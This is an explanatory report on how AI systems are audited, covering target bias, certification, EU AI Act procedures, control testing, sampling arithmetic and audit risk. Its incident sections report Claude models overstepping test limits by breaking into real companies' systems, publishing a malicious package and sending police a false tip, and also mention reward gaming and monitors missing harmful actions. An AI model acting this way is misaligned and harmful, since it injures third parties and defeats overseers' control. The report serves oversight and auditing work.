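| Removing that gap would raise the Black share of automatic places to 46.5% | Scores, race and health records |
| Patients with the same score cost about the same | Scores, race and insurance claims |
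| The choice of target caused the gap | Knowledge of the target, together with the health and cost data |
| A different target would choose different patients | Training data and the ability to train new models |

An auditor with the scores and outcome data could therefore have measured the harm without knowing how the developer built the algorithm. But Obermeyer and colleagues observe that outsiders who lack the training data, the objective and the method can only guess at the cause of such a disparity. Because the researchers knew the cause, they could work with the manufacturer to try a target that combined health with cost, which reduced the disparity by 84%.

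A process audit without outcome data would also have been insufficient. An auditor who read that the target was cost might have wondered whether cost was a good measure of need, but could not have known the size of the error. The choice was not obviously careless, since part of the programme's purpose was to save money and the Society of Actuaries had compared ten leading algorithms by how well they predicted cost. An auditor who judged the choice by normal industry practice would probably have approved it.

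Human review corrected little of the problem. Doctors made the final enrollment decisions for most patients, and 19.2% of those enrolled were Black. Choosing randomly among patients with similar scores would have made that share 18.3%, while choosing the patients whom the researchers' health model predicted to be sickest would have made it 26.9%. An auditor would have been wrong to treat "a doctor reviews each case" in the design documents as protection against bias.

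Later work gives auditors more to ask about. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* argues that when a tool's target is a stand-in for the outcome its users care about, adding inputs can make the tool worse at predicting that outcome. This happens when, with all other inputs held fixed, an input is associated with higher values of the stand-in but lower values of the true outcome, or the reverse. So the auditor should also find out why the developer chose each input. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* tested a method for comparing possible targets and identified the bias in the cost target from 1,024 patients' records, 3% of those available. That suggests a developer could make this check before training the full model.

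### What a management-system certificate attests

A company can also have an outside body certify how it manages AI. The main standard is ISO/IEC 42001, which ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission published in 2023. It covers an organisation's management system, meaning the policies, roles and routines it uses to direct its work. The organisation must adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, keep records, audit itself and correct what goes wrong. Senior managers must review how well the management system works. An annex lists 38 controls, and an organisation that leaves any out must justify this in a "statement of applicability".

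The certifier first reviews the organisation's documents and checks whether it is ready. It then interviews staff and samples records to see whether staff follow the system. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter surveillance audit at least once a year.

ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the certifiers. It builds on ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems, which includes rules on impartiality. The additions for AI include requirements for auditors' competence and the time a certifier must allow for an audit. These requirements make a certificate more credible but don't widen what it covers.

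An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate means that a certifier examined a sample of evidence and found that the management system, within a stated scope, met the standard. It doesn't mean that any particular model is accurate, fair or safe. The standard sets no maximum error rate and no minimum ratio between groups' selection rates, and organisations largely decide for themselves which risks to accept. Two certified developers could therefore sell hiring tools with very different effects on women. The scope may also cover only one product or part of the business, so a customer should read the scope and the statement of applicability before relying on the certificate.

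Gomez and colleagues note that leading AI companies publish ISO certificates and SOC 2 reports, which concern a service provider's controls in areas such as security. They find little evidence that outside assurance covers company-wide governance or whether companies follow their own safety frameworks.

### Two routes under the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act will require providers of "high-risk" systems, including hiring tools, to show that the systems meet its requirements before selling them. The act provides two main procedures for this process, which is called a conformity assessment.

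Under the internal control procedure in *Annex VI*, the provider assesses itself. It verifies that its quality management system complies with the act and checks its technical documentation against the requirements. It also verifies that the design process and the plans for monitoring the product after sale match the documentation. The annex doesn't require a new test of the model, although other parts of the act require providers to test high-risk systems during development and document the results. Nobody independent has to take part, so an internal control assessment isn't necessarily an audit.

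Under *Annex VII*, a "notified body", an organisation designated by a member state, examines the quality management system and the technical documentation, then monitors the quality system. The notified body can get full access to the training and test data where it needs them. It may ask for further tests, and must run its own if the provider's tests don't satisfy it. It can obtain the trained model and its parameters only after other reasonable ways of checking have proved insufficient. A notified body that is satisfied with the provider's tests could therefore approve a system without querying it. Cen and Alur, who want every auditor to be able to query the trained model, would consider this too little, though *Annex VII* does let the auditor demand more when the documents are unconvincing.

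*Article 43* determines which procedure applies. A provider of biometric systems, such as face recognition, may choose internal control or a notified body if it has fully applied the official European standards. If it hasn't, or if the standards don't exist yet, it must use a notified body. For the other sensitive uses listed in the act, including hiring and education, providers must use internal control. The act gives notified bodies no role in assessing hiring and education systems, although Verma and colleagues describe them as doing so.

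AI in a product that already has its own safety law, such as a medical device or a lift, goes through the usual assessment for that product. An amendment this year added an examination of the quality management system. If the product's own law lets manufacturers assess it themselves, they don't have to choose an outside assessor just because it contains high-risk AI.

The amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), also postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from August 2, 2026. They now apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in the act, including hiring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) explains that many of the standards and guidelines are still in development. One is prEN 18285.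 VDE, a German engineering association, describes it as a framework for notified bodies that would specify the evidence to expect for each requirement.

Systems on the market before these dates are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly. A hiring tool that goes on sale in November 2027 could stay outside the requirements for years. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, whether or not the design changes.

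A provider must also repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification". Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the current definition as a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. A developer who retrains a hiring tool every month could describe the retraining in the original assessment and so avoid a new one each time. An auditor would then need to check that each update stayed within the plan.

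### Who can stop a release

A signature on a release form is weak evidence of scrutiny if the person who signed had no power to refuse. An audit of governance therefore examines who may approve a release, who can block it, how staff raise concerns and what the board finds out.

An auditor can examine a release gate, a point at which work must stop until someone confirms that the model meets set conditions. The auditor could choose a past release in which the model missed a safety threshold and find out who learned of the result and how long that took. They could also check whether the person who decided to go ahead had that authority, and whether the board saw the test result itself or a summary from the team that wanted to release the model. The auditor should also look for bad results that nobody escalated, since a log of escalated concerns won't contain them.

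Gomez and colleagues expect governance audits to cost less than tests of models and to interfere less with releases. The audits' findings should also stay valid for longer, because lines of authority change less often than models or methods of attack. These are judgments rather than measurements, and a reorganisation or the departure of a safety lead could make a finding out of date immediately. Governance audits also provide only indirect evidence about harm, because a board can ask good questions about a model that nobody has tested properly.

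The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks companies that sign it to assign responsibility for assessing how they manage their most serious risks, and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body. They can choose who does the assessment, and an internal audit team is one option. Gomez and colleagues wrote partly to show how that could work.

### Sound policy and failed practice at Equifax

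Before the 2017 breach at the credit agency Equifax, its written policy required staff to fix critical software flaws within 48 hours. A US Senate investigation reported in 2019 that the company had not followed this policy.

In 2015, Equifax's internal auditors found more than 8,500 known flaws that staff had not repaired. The company relied largely on an honour system, and nobody did a follow-up audit. In March 2017 the US government warned of a critical flaw in Apache Struts, a widely used program for building websites. Equifax's security team emailed more than 400 employees and told them to install the repair within 48 hours. The developer who knew that a vulnerable system used Struts wasn't on the list. The company then scanned its network and missed the flaw.

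Attackers got in through that system in May. Equifax didn't notice until late July, partly because an expired security certificate had prevented it from inspecting encrypted traffic. The breach exposed the personal data of about 147 million people.

An auditor who read only the policy in 2016 would have found a sensible deadline. The internal auditors in 2015 did better because they compared the policy with the state of the computers. They seem to have done this well, but the company failed to act on their findings. At an AI developer, this year's auditor can quickly make the equivalent check by finding out whether staff fixed the problems in last year's audit report. Auditors need control tests to find out whether safeguards work when someone attacks them.

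### Does auditing the process replace scrutiny of results?

Michael Power, a British professor of accounting, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that auditors increasingly examined an organisation's systems for controlling its work instead of the work itself. Organisations responded, he said, by building systems that were easy to audit. This reassured the public but might not improve the schools, hospitals or companies being audited. Verma and colleagues quote Power's description of auditing as "an active process of making things auditable".

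The objection applies to AI. A developer might introduce a form for assessing each model's social impact, and an auditor might confirm that staff completed all 30, without anyone checking whether the models discriminate. *The argument for holistic AI audits* similarly warns that the EU's audits of online platforms can approve well-meant safeguards that don't work.

The main reply is that some risks produce no measurable result until it is too late. Raji and colleagues point out that outsiders tend to audit AI systems after launch, when they have already harmed people. Waiting for outcomes is even worse if the outcome is a child's death or an attack with a weapon designed with a model's help.

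Testing alone can establish little about rare disasters, as aviation shows. Raji and colleagues cite a standard for critical aircraft systems of at most one failure in a billion hours of use. By the 3/n rule, an auditor would need to observe about 3 billion hours without a failure to confirm that a system meets this standard. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would take about 340 years to log that many hours. Aviation regulators therefore have to rely heavily on how manufacturers design, analyse and check their systems.

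But aviation also has decades of accident records, which give regulators some idea of which practices make aircraft safer. AI developers have nothing comparable for most severe risks, so it is much less certain that a good process will produce a safe model. Trusted processes can fail even in aviation, as Raji and colleagues note in discussing the Boeing 737 MAX accidents. They also warn that business interests can weaken safety standards.

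The reply gives the developer of a hiring tool little excuse for relying on paperwork, because the employer can count how many women and men the tool selects. An auditor who has those records should examine them, however good the paperwork looks. Power's objection is harder to answer when a developer claims that its model will never help anyone build a biological weapon. The auditor can't wait to see whether that claim holds, and has to combine evidence about the process with whatever tests of the model and its safeguards are possible beforehand.

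## Testing the controls around a model

Equifax had thousands of unrepaired software flaws despite having a sensible rule about repairing them. An auditor has to test a safeguard to learn whether it works, and the right test depends on what the safeguard is supposed to do and when.

### Preventing, detecting and correcting failures

AI companies use preventive, detective and corrective controls. Preventive controls are meant to stop a failure before it happens, detective controls to reveal a failure that has already begun, and corrective controls to limit the damage or stop a repeat.

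| Control | Type | How it should work | Signs of trouble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release gate | Preventive | Nobody releases a model until a named person confirms that it passed set tests | A release with no approval, or with one dated afterwards |
| Limits on access to weights | Preventive | Only listed staff and programs can read the files | A working account that belongs to someone who has left |
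| Monitoring | Detective | A program or person reads records of what the model did and flags problems | Flags nobody opened, or activity that never reached the monitor |
| Incident response | Corrective | Staff stop the model, tell the people affected and fix the cause | Late warnings, or repairs nobody finished |

One measure can do several of these jobs. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, which checks for signs that a model is trying to escape a test environment. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. As an example of correction, the same post reports that in February 2026 the company threw away three days of training on one model after it saw signs that the model was learning to game its rewards.

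A company that relies on a single preventive control may not notice when it fails, because a broken access limit, for example, looks the same as a working one until somebody exploits it.

### Design and operation

A control has design effectiveness if it would achieve its aim when working as described. It has operating effectiveness if it did work as described throughout the audit period. Suppose a company allows only approved engineers to read a model's weights. If the rule leaves out backup copies, the control lacks design effectiveness. If the rule covers every copy, but an engineer who left in March still had access in June, the design is sound and the control lacks operating effectiveness.

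Auditors usually check a control's design first, since sampling the records of a control that couldn't work wastes time. They can follow one case from start to finish and ask at each step which failures would get past the controls. They also need to look for missing controls, which the records of existing ones won't reveal.

Operation takes longer to test. Gomez and colleagues see realism as the main advantage of auditing these controls, because the auditor learns whether they work in live systems and not just in a test set-up. One test of each kind of case may be enough for an ordinary program that blocks any release without an approval code, as long as the auditor also checks that nobody changed it during the year. A monitor built on an AI model needs many more test cases, because it can give different results for similar cases.

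### Four ways to test a human review

Suppose a company lets an AI agent write and run code on its servers. An automated monitor flags actions that seem to fall outside the agent's task. A human reviewer must open each flag within 24 hours, read the record of what the agent did, and either escalate the case or dismiss it with a written reason. Auditors have four standard procedures for testing whether such a control worked, listed here from the weakest evidence to the strongest: inquiry, observation, inspection and reperformance.

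Inquiry means asking people. The auditor might ask reviewers how they recognise a false alarm, what happens at weekends, and whether anyone has told them to clear the queue faster. The answers help the auditor decide where to look. But reviewers may describe the procedure in the manual instead of the one they follow, so auditors don't accept inquiry alone as evidence that a control works.

The auditor can use observation, such as sitting beside a reviewer for an afternoon to see whether they open the full record or read only the monitor's one-line summary. But people tend to take more care when an auditor is in the room, and one afternoon is poor evidence about a night shift six months earlier.

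Inspection can cover the whole year. The auditor picks past flags and checks that each has a reviewer's name, a time, a decision and a reason, and that escalated cases reached someone who acted on them. Timestamps are often the most useful part of the record, because a reviewer who dismissed a 30-hour run after twelve seconds can't have read it. But a record can be complete and in order even when the reviewer dismissed the flag carelessly.

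In reperformance, a competent auditor judges each case again from the original records, without seeing the reviewers' decisions, and then compares the results. This is the best way to catch reviewers who finish on time and fill in every field but reach the wrong answer. Anthropic found this problem in a related control. Its monitors flagged faulty training environments (the simulated tasks a model practises on), but human reviewers wrongly dismissed some of the flags as false alarms, so the faulty environments stayed in training longer.

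Reperformance also takes the most time of the four methods, particularly when each record covers many hours of work. An auditor might therefore question all the reviewers, observe two or three, inspect a sample of records and reperform the review for some of them.

### What 59 clean reviews support

The size of the sample follows from the same reasoning as the 3/n bound on a model's failure rate. Suppose the auditor can tolerate lapses in 5% of reviews. At that rate, the chance that a random sample contains no lapse is

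0.95^58 ≈ 0.051 for 58 reviews, and

0.95^59 ≈ 0.048 for 59 reviews.

An auditor who checks 59 reviews and finds no lapse can be 95% confident that the lapse rate is at most 5%, because a clean result would happen less than 5% of the time if the rate were higher. This is the smallest sample that supports that conclusion. Lowering the limit to 1% would take 299 clean reviews.

A single lapse among the 59 raises the limit to about 7.8%. The auditor would have needed 93 reviews with no more than one lapse to support the original 5%. A fairly good control will often fail this test, since reviewers who lapse 1% of the time will produce at least one lapse in about 45% of samples of 59. The auditor should decide beforehand what to do if a lapse appears, because adding reviews until the result looks acceptable makes the stated confidence wrong.

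The calculation also requires a random sample from a complete list that covers the whole period. If the company changed the review procedure in September, the auditor needs one sample from before the change and another from after it. If there were only a dozen release approvals all year, it's simpler to check all twelve.

The auditor also has to choose carefully what counts as a lapse. Suppose 2% of flags concern real misbehaviour and the reviewers dismiss every flag without thinking. They will be wrong only 2% of the time, which is within the 5% tolerance, and there is about a 30% chance that a sample of 59 will contain no wrong decisions, although the review catches nothing. The auditor should therefore test the reviewers separately on cases they ought to escalate, and may have to plant some if there aren't enough real ones.

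This arithmetic can't reveal a badly designed control. The reviewers see only what the monitor flags, so if it misses nine harmful actions out of ten, those nine never enter the sample and the auditor can still find 59 flawless reviews. To detect such failures, the auditor has to sample activity that the monitor didn't flag, or run known examples of misbehaviour through the monitor.

### Four incidents in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests

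In September 2026 Anthropic published an account of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests. The tests were "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic ran them without the filters that normally block cyberattacks, to measure what the models could do. Its partner Irregular, a security company, had built the test environments.

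The prompts told Claude that it had no internet access, but it did. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company's first report, attributes the error to a misunderstanding with Irregular. One model attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. Another published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran. A third broke into an unrelated company's application and stopped when it realised the target was real.

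Anthropic began to look for such cases on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test environment. It searched 141,006 test runs and found three incidents within a day. It used AI agents for the search because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose quickly. The search missed a set of transcripts from other runs with internet access. Anthropic found them in August while assembling material for METR, which had agreed to investigate, and they contained a fourth incident, from January.

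Different controls failed along the way, and an auditor could have tested each of them.

| What happened | Control that failed | Procedure that could have shown it |
|---|---|---|
| The test environment had an open internet connection | Network isolation, which nobody had properly verified | Reperformance: try to reach an outside address from inside the environment |
| Runs went on for 10 to 34 hours and nobody intervened | Live monitoring, which Anthropic used for only some high-risk tests | Inquiry about who monitors each kind of test, then inspection of the alerts |
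| The incidents stayed undiscovered for months | Later review of transcripts, which generally covered only a sample | Inspection of which runs the reviews covered and how staff chose them |
| The July search missed a set of transcripts | The check that the search covered every relevant run | Inspection: compare the list of searched runs with a separate record of all runs |

The network test takes by far the least effort of these and would probably have prevented all four incidents. An auditor who listed the test environments and checked each connection could have found the fault before any model ran. Reading transcripts at random would have been nearly useless. The first three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs, so an auditor who picked 59 runs would have had about one chance in 400 of seeing any of the six.

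Anthropic wrote in August that it had been relying largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It had put a lot of work into other controls. In April it began a company-wide security effort, and it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy and monitored its internal coding agents. But this work missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties. An auditor who sampled the monitoring of coding agents could have got an excellent result and learned nothing about Irregular's environments. Brundage and colleagues call this kind of abstraction error portfolio blindness.

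The missed transcripts are a problem of completeness. Searching or sampling a list supports conclusions only about that list, and the people who compiled it may not know what they left out. Financial auditors check for omissions by comparing records that different people or systems produced, such as invoices and delivery records. The auditor could have compared the searched transcripts with the computing logs for every test. METR didn't find the fourth incident, but Anthropic might not have found it either if it hadn't been preparing for an outside review.

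Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and picked out 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. This is fairly reassuring, but four incidents are a small test. If the search had the same chance of catching each serious incident, finding all four gives 95% confidence only that this chance was at least 47%. Its designers also knew about those four incidents. Planting a few dozen varied examples would have given a much better estimate of how many it was likely to miss.

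Anthropic also checked whether its monitors would have caught the incidents. Its new live monitors caught this behaviour reliably. The filters on Claude Fable 5, one of its public models, would have blocked the three main incidents, and the classifiers in its coding product would have blocked two of the three. A new monitor that reads transcripts afterwards would have missed the malicious package case, because it accepted the model's mistaken reasoning that nothing in the environment was real. Sampling that monitor's records would not have revealed the weakness, because the monitor would have been working as designed.

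Anthropic now asks its partners to verify before every evaluation that the environment has no internet access, and to monitor runs as they happen. It also asks them to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims, such as "You do not have internet access", because the instruction still applies if the network turns out to be open. An auditor could test whether partners do these things, starting with the records of their checks before each run.

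### A false tip to the police

On July 18, 2026, during another automated test, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had asked it to make up example tasks on randomly selected webpages and carry them out. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but didn't rule out filling in forms. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description.

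Anthropic told the police on October 7 about a false tip Claude had submitted, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police found the tip marked as spam in the website's records and confirmed that it had never reached investigators. They called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

The list of forbidden actions was the preventive control, and it was badly designed. An auditor could have found the gap by reading the list and asking what else a model can do on a webpage. The spam label limited the harm, but it came from the police website, and Anthropic had no reason to count on it.

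The delay could reflect either of two controls. The time until Anthropic noticed the tip measures its monitoring, and the time from then until it told the police measures its incident response. An auditor would get both dates from the incident record. In July, the company had notified Irregular and the affected organisations three days after identifying the break-ins, so it could act quickly once it knew about a problem.

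Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which disclosed the tip and other cases, describes their real-world impact as minimal. Even so, the company has switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. This gives auditors a clear condition to check before access is restored.

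### Nine Dutch government algorithms

The Netherlands Court of Audit, which independently examines the Dutch government's spending and policy, carried out an early full audit of this kind. It first had to write the criteria, because the government had no basic requirements for algorithms. After consulting many government organisations, it published the criteria in *Understanding algorithms* (2021).

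The criteria cover four areas, with ethical principles such as fairness and transparency running through all of them.

- Governance includes who is responsible for the algorithm, whether anyone reassesses its risks, what the contract with an outside supplier requires, and whether anyone monitors the results.
- Model and data includes checks for bias in each.
- Privacy includes an assessment of the effects on personal data, a limit on how much data the organisation collects, and a public privacy policy.
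- IT management includes who can get into the system, who can change it, and whether there are backups.

The Court then chose nine algorithms that were in use, had a large effect on people or businesses, and seemed likely to have problems. Its auditors answered the framework's questions for each algorithm and scored the risk that remained after the organisation's own measures. An algorithm failed if that risk was high on any of the main points. The Court's full report, *Algoritmes getoetst* (Algemene Rekenkamer, 2022), gives the results.

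| Result | What the algorithms do |
|---|---|
| Met the criteria | Help decide who is medically fit to drive; match traffic fines to names and addresses; alert local authorities to possible errors in welfare payments |
| Fell short mainly on IT management | Help decide applications for housing benefit, state pensions and pandemic aid for businesses |
| Fell short in several areas | Check the quality of passport photographs; predict where and when crime will occur; search for earlier registrations of foreign nationals |

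*An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022), an English summary from the Netherlands Court of Audit, reports that three of the nine algorithms passed and six failed. All three that passed were technically simple, but so were four of the six that failed, and their problems were mostly ordinary. For example, six of the nine organisations didn't know which staff had access to the algorithm and its data. The Court had been testing access controls in its yearly audits of government for years before it looked at algorithms.

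The agency responsible for identity documents had left a supplier to develop and manage the photo checker, without a clear agreement about what it should do. The Court wrote that the algorithm had become a black box to the agency, which couldn't check whether it still worked as intended. Several organisations treated a lack of error messages as evidence that nothing was wrong. Gordon Davis had warned accountants in 1968 about the limits of error listings.

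The Court chose to audit algorithms that it expected to have problems, so the failure rate of six in nine can't be applied to the rest of the government, as the Court acknowledges in its report. It also left out algorithms that were no longer in use, including a model that selected benefit applications for manual checks. The Dutch data protection authority had already found the model's use of nationality discriminatory.

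The minister responsible for digital policy promised to work with the organisations on the faults. In its news release, *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022), the Court called the responses of the police and the migration service particularly worrying because they seemed to conflict with the minister's intentions. Two years later, it surveyed the government's use of AI and found at least 120 systems. Organisations had paid little or no attention to the risks of almost half of them, according to NL Times' *Government organizations use at least 120 AI systems* (2024).

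Similar faults have since turned up at the Dutch probation service. In February 2026, justice ministry inspectors criticised the algorithms it used to assess the risk of reoffending (DutchNews.nl, *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks*, 2026). This suggests that the Court's published criteria hadn't led every agency to check its own systems. It isn't evidence that the nine organisations audited in 2022 ignored their results, because the probation service wasn't one of them.

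### How often the model fails

The Dutch audit could not establish how many people the algorithms had treated wrongly, which would have required examining the decisions themselves. Most of the organisations had not checked for bias, and the Court concluded only that it couldn't rule bias out. For the pandemic aid, nobody had compared applications with awards closely enough to know whether the right businesses got the money.

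Better controls wouldn't have removed this limit. Suppose an auditor finds that a monitor catches 95% of a model's harmful actions. About five will get through in a year if the model attempts 100, and about 5,000 if it attempts 100,000. The test result is the same in both cases because it measures how reliably the monitor catches harmful actions, not how often the model attempts them.

To learn about this, Anthropic had to test the models separately, in a simulated exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted targets. Claude Mythos 5, the model that had published the malicious package, took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30%. Anthropic is cautious about the lower figure because the newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that the exercise was simulated. Even so,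 checking the network connection or the monitors could not have revealed a difference between the models.

A control's records depend on how well the control works as well as on how the model behaves. If the number of flagged actions falls from 200 a month to 100, the model may be misbehaving less, or the monitor may be missing more. An auditor can begin to tell which by running the same set of known bad examples through the monitor in both months. If the monitor catches as many the second time, the drop probably comes from a change in the model or in the tasks people give it.

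## Deciding how much to test the model and how much to rely on controls

An auditor who has good evidence that a monitor works may be able to test the model less than one who doubts the monitor. Financial auditors have made this kind of trade-off for more than forty years, and they use a simple formula to think about it.

### The audit risk formula

The formula is

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk.

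- Audit risk is the chance that there is a serious fault and the auditor still gives a favourable conclusion.
- Inherent risk is the chance that a serious fault would arise if there were no controls.
- Control risk is the chance that the controls would fail to prevent such a fault, or to detect and correct it in time.
- Detection risk is the chance that the auditor's own direct tests would miss a fault that got past the controls.

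These definitions adapt *AS 1101*, a standard from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of US listed companies. The original definitions concern a "material misstatement", an error or fraud large enough to matter to people who rely on the accounts.

Inherent risk and control risk depend on the company, so the auditor can only estimate them. The auditor can lower detection risk by doing more or better direct tests, which accountants call substantive tests. The usual method is therefore to choose an acceptable audit risk, estimate the company's two risks and solve for the third:

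detection risk = audit risk / (inherent risk × control risk).

The multiplication is less firmly established in auditing standards than this suggests. AS 1101 describes audit risk only as "a function of" its parts. The multiplication appears in an appendix to PCAOB's *AS 2315*, on sampling. The appendix also splits detection risk into the risk that broad comparisons, such as this year's figures against last year's, miss an error and the risk that a sample of individual items misses it. The Texas Society of CPAs' *Enhanced Auditor Guidance for Identifying and Assessing the Risk of Material Misstatement* also multiplies inherent risk by control risk. The EU's rules for auditing large online platforms also use the terms inherent risk, control risk and detection risk.

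### A worked example

Suppose the developer of the hiring tool claims that it uses wrong employment dates for fewer than 1% of applicants. As a control, a second program rereads each CV and sends any mismatch to a person, who corrects the dates before the tool scores the applicant. The auditor plans to compare a random sample of scored applications with the original CVs and will accept an audit risk of 5%. Based on experience with similar software, the auditor puts the inherent risk at 80%, meaning an 80% chance that the error rate would be 1% or more without the second program.

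An auditor who hasn't tested the control has to assume that it doesn't help, which means a control risk of 100%:

detection risk = 0.05 / (0.80 × 1) = 6.25%.

Now suppose the auditor tests the control and estimates that it would fail to bring a bad error rate below 1% only a quarter of the time:

detection risk = 0.05 / (0.80 × 0.25) = 25%.

At a 1% error rate, the chance that n applications are all clean is 0.99^n. The auditor must check enough applications to bring that chance down to the permitted detection risk or lower. This requires 276 clean applications if the auditor doesn't rely on the control and 138 if they do. Testing the control is worthwhile if it takes less work than checking the other 138 applications.

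The two audits have the same audit risk, but their favourable conclusions aren't equally trustworthy. Suppose there are 100 such tools and the auditor passes every tool that meets the claim. Without effective controls, 80 tools have the fault. The auditor misses the fault in 5 of them and passes the 20 good tools, so 5 of the 25 favourable conclusions (20%) are wrong. With the control, only 20 tools still have the fault. The auditor again misses it in 5 but passes 80 good tools, so 5 of the 85 favourable conclusions (about 6%) are wrong. People who rely on an audit report should therefore want to know both the audit risk and how likely the fault was before the auditor began testing.

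### Failures of one in a million

A 1% error rate might be tolerable for employment dates, but a developer would want a far lower rate for a chatbot giving out instructions for a weapon. Suppose the tolerable rate is one conversation in a million and the risks are otherwise the same.

| | No reliance on controls | Control risk of 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted detection risk | 6.25% | 25% |
| Clean tests for a tolerable rate of 1% | 276 | 138 |
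| Clean tests for a tolerable rate of one in a million | About 2.77 million | About 1.39 million |

If a person took one minute to grade each conversation, the larger test would take about 23 years of full-time work and the smaller one nearly 12.

For a low tolerable failure rate p, the number of clean tests is approximately

n ≈ ln(inherent risk × control risk / audit risk) / p.

The three risks have a fairly small effect on sample size because they enter the formula through a logarithm. Cutting the acceptable audit risk from 5% to 1% raises the first sample only from 276 to 437. Cutting p from 1% to one in a million makes the sample about 10,000 times larger, and modest reliance on controls does little to offset this.

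Auditors can do better by testing the model and the control separately, because they can plant failures to see whether the control catches them instead of waiting for rare ones to occur. Suppose the auditor switches off the chatbot's filter and finds no dangerous answers in 30,000 ordinary conversations. This supports a failure rate of at most about 1 in 10,000. The auditor then gives the filter 299 dangerous answers, and it blocks them all, which supports a miss rate of at most 1 in 100. Together, these limits imply that at most one conversation in a million ends with a dangerous answer reaching the user. Each limit has 95% confidence, so the auditor can be at least 90% confident in both.

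That is about 30,300 tests instead of millions, but this only holds if the planted answers are as hard to catch as the ones the model would produce. For example, if someone finds a prompt that makes the chatbot write its instructions in code, the filter may miss nearly all of those answers.

### When the standards require each kind of test

The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), Britain's audit regulator, publishes the international standard on identifying risks as *ISA (UK) 315 (Revised July 2020)* (2020). The standard requires auditors to assess inherent risk and control risk separately, and an auditor who doesn't plan to test the controls can't treat them as reducing the risk. Factors that raise inherent risk include complexity, subjectivity, change, uncertainty and possible management bias, most of which apply to a new AI model.

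FRC's *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 330 (Revised July 2017)* (2022) covers how auditors respond to the risks. It requires them to test any control that they use as a reason to do fewer direct tests. They must also test controls when direct tests alone can't provide enough evidence, which can happen when a business keeps all its records in one computer system and there is nothing outside the system to compare them with. PCAOB's *AS 2301* gives accounting estimates from complex models as another example.

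Direct tests are also weak at finding things that nobody recorded. The PCAOB points out in its sampling standard that asking customers to confirm the debts listed in a company's books won't reveal debts that the company left out. Similarly, an AI auditor who checks only the conversations that a monitor flagged won't find those the monitor missed.

Good controls don't remove the need for direct tests either. Under the current ISA 330, the auditor must directly test every material type of transaction, account balance and disclosure, whatever the assessed risk. The PCAOB has a similar rule. The FRC's text of ISA 330 gives two reasons: the auditor's assessment is a judgment and may have missed a risk, and all controls have limits, including the possibility that managers override them. At an AI company, the equivalent of an override might be a chief executive ordering the release of a model that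 failed its tests.

An auditor also cannot infer that the controls work from direct tests that find no errors. In the hiring example, the first program may have read the dates so accurately that the second had no errors to catch. A serious error, however, is evidence against the controls, because they should have caught it.

The rule on direct tests may soon change. In August the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB, 2026) published proposed revisions to ISA 330 and two related standards, with comments due by December 15. The proposal would remove the requirement to test every material item directly, according to *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026), a summary by Australia's standard-setter, the AUASB. Auditors could rely on control tests alone if the inherent risk wasn't near the top of the range, the risk wasn't "significant",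 and the controls reduced it to an acceptably low level. The final version is due in the last quarter of 2027, according to the IAASB's *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026), and the current rule applies until a new one takes effect. Even under the proposal, a claim about catastrophic harm would probably be too risky for control tests alone.

### Choosing the mix for an AI claim

An AI auditor can reason the same way, starting with a claim specific enough to test, such as "With its filter on, this version gives weapons instructions in at most one conversation in a million."

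The auditor then asks what would make the claim true.

- If the model is supposed to be unable to do something, the auditor should try hard to make it succeed, with the filters off and preferably with retraining. The controls around a model are no evidence that it lacks an ability.
- If the model is able to do it but supposedly tends not to, the claim is about its dispositions. The auditor needs tests that resemble real use and some evidence that the model doesn't recognise them as tests. Retraining is less useful here, because it can change the dispositions that the auditor wants to measure.
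- If something outside the model is supposed to prevent or catch the harm, the auditor has to test that safeguard.

The right balance between testing and controls can change from one model to the next. Gomez and colleagues note that arguments from inability have justified a strong focus on testing models, but reach their limits as models cross higher capability thresholds. A developer that used to argue that its model couldn't cause harm then has to argue that the model wouldn't, or that controls would stop it, and the earlier tests don't support either claim.

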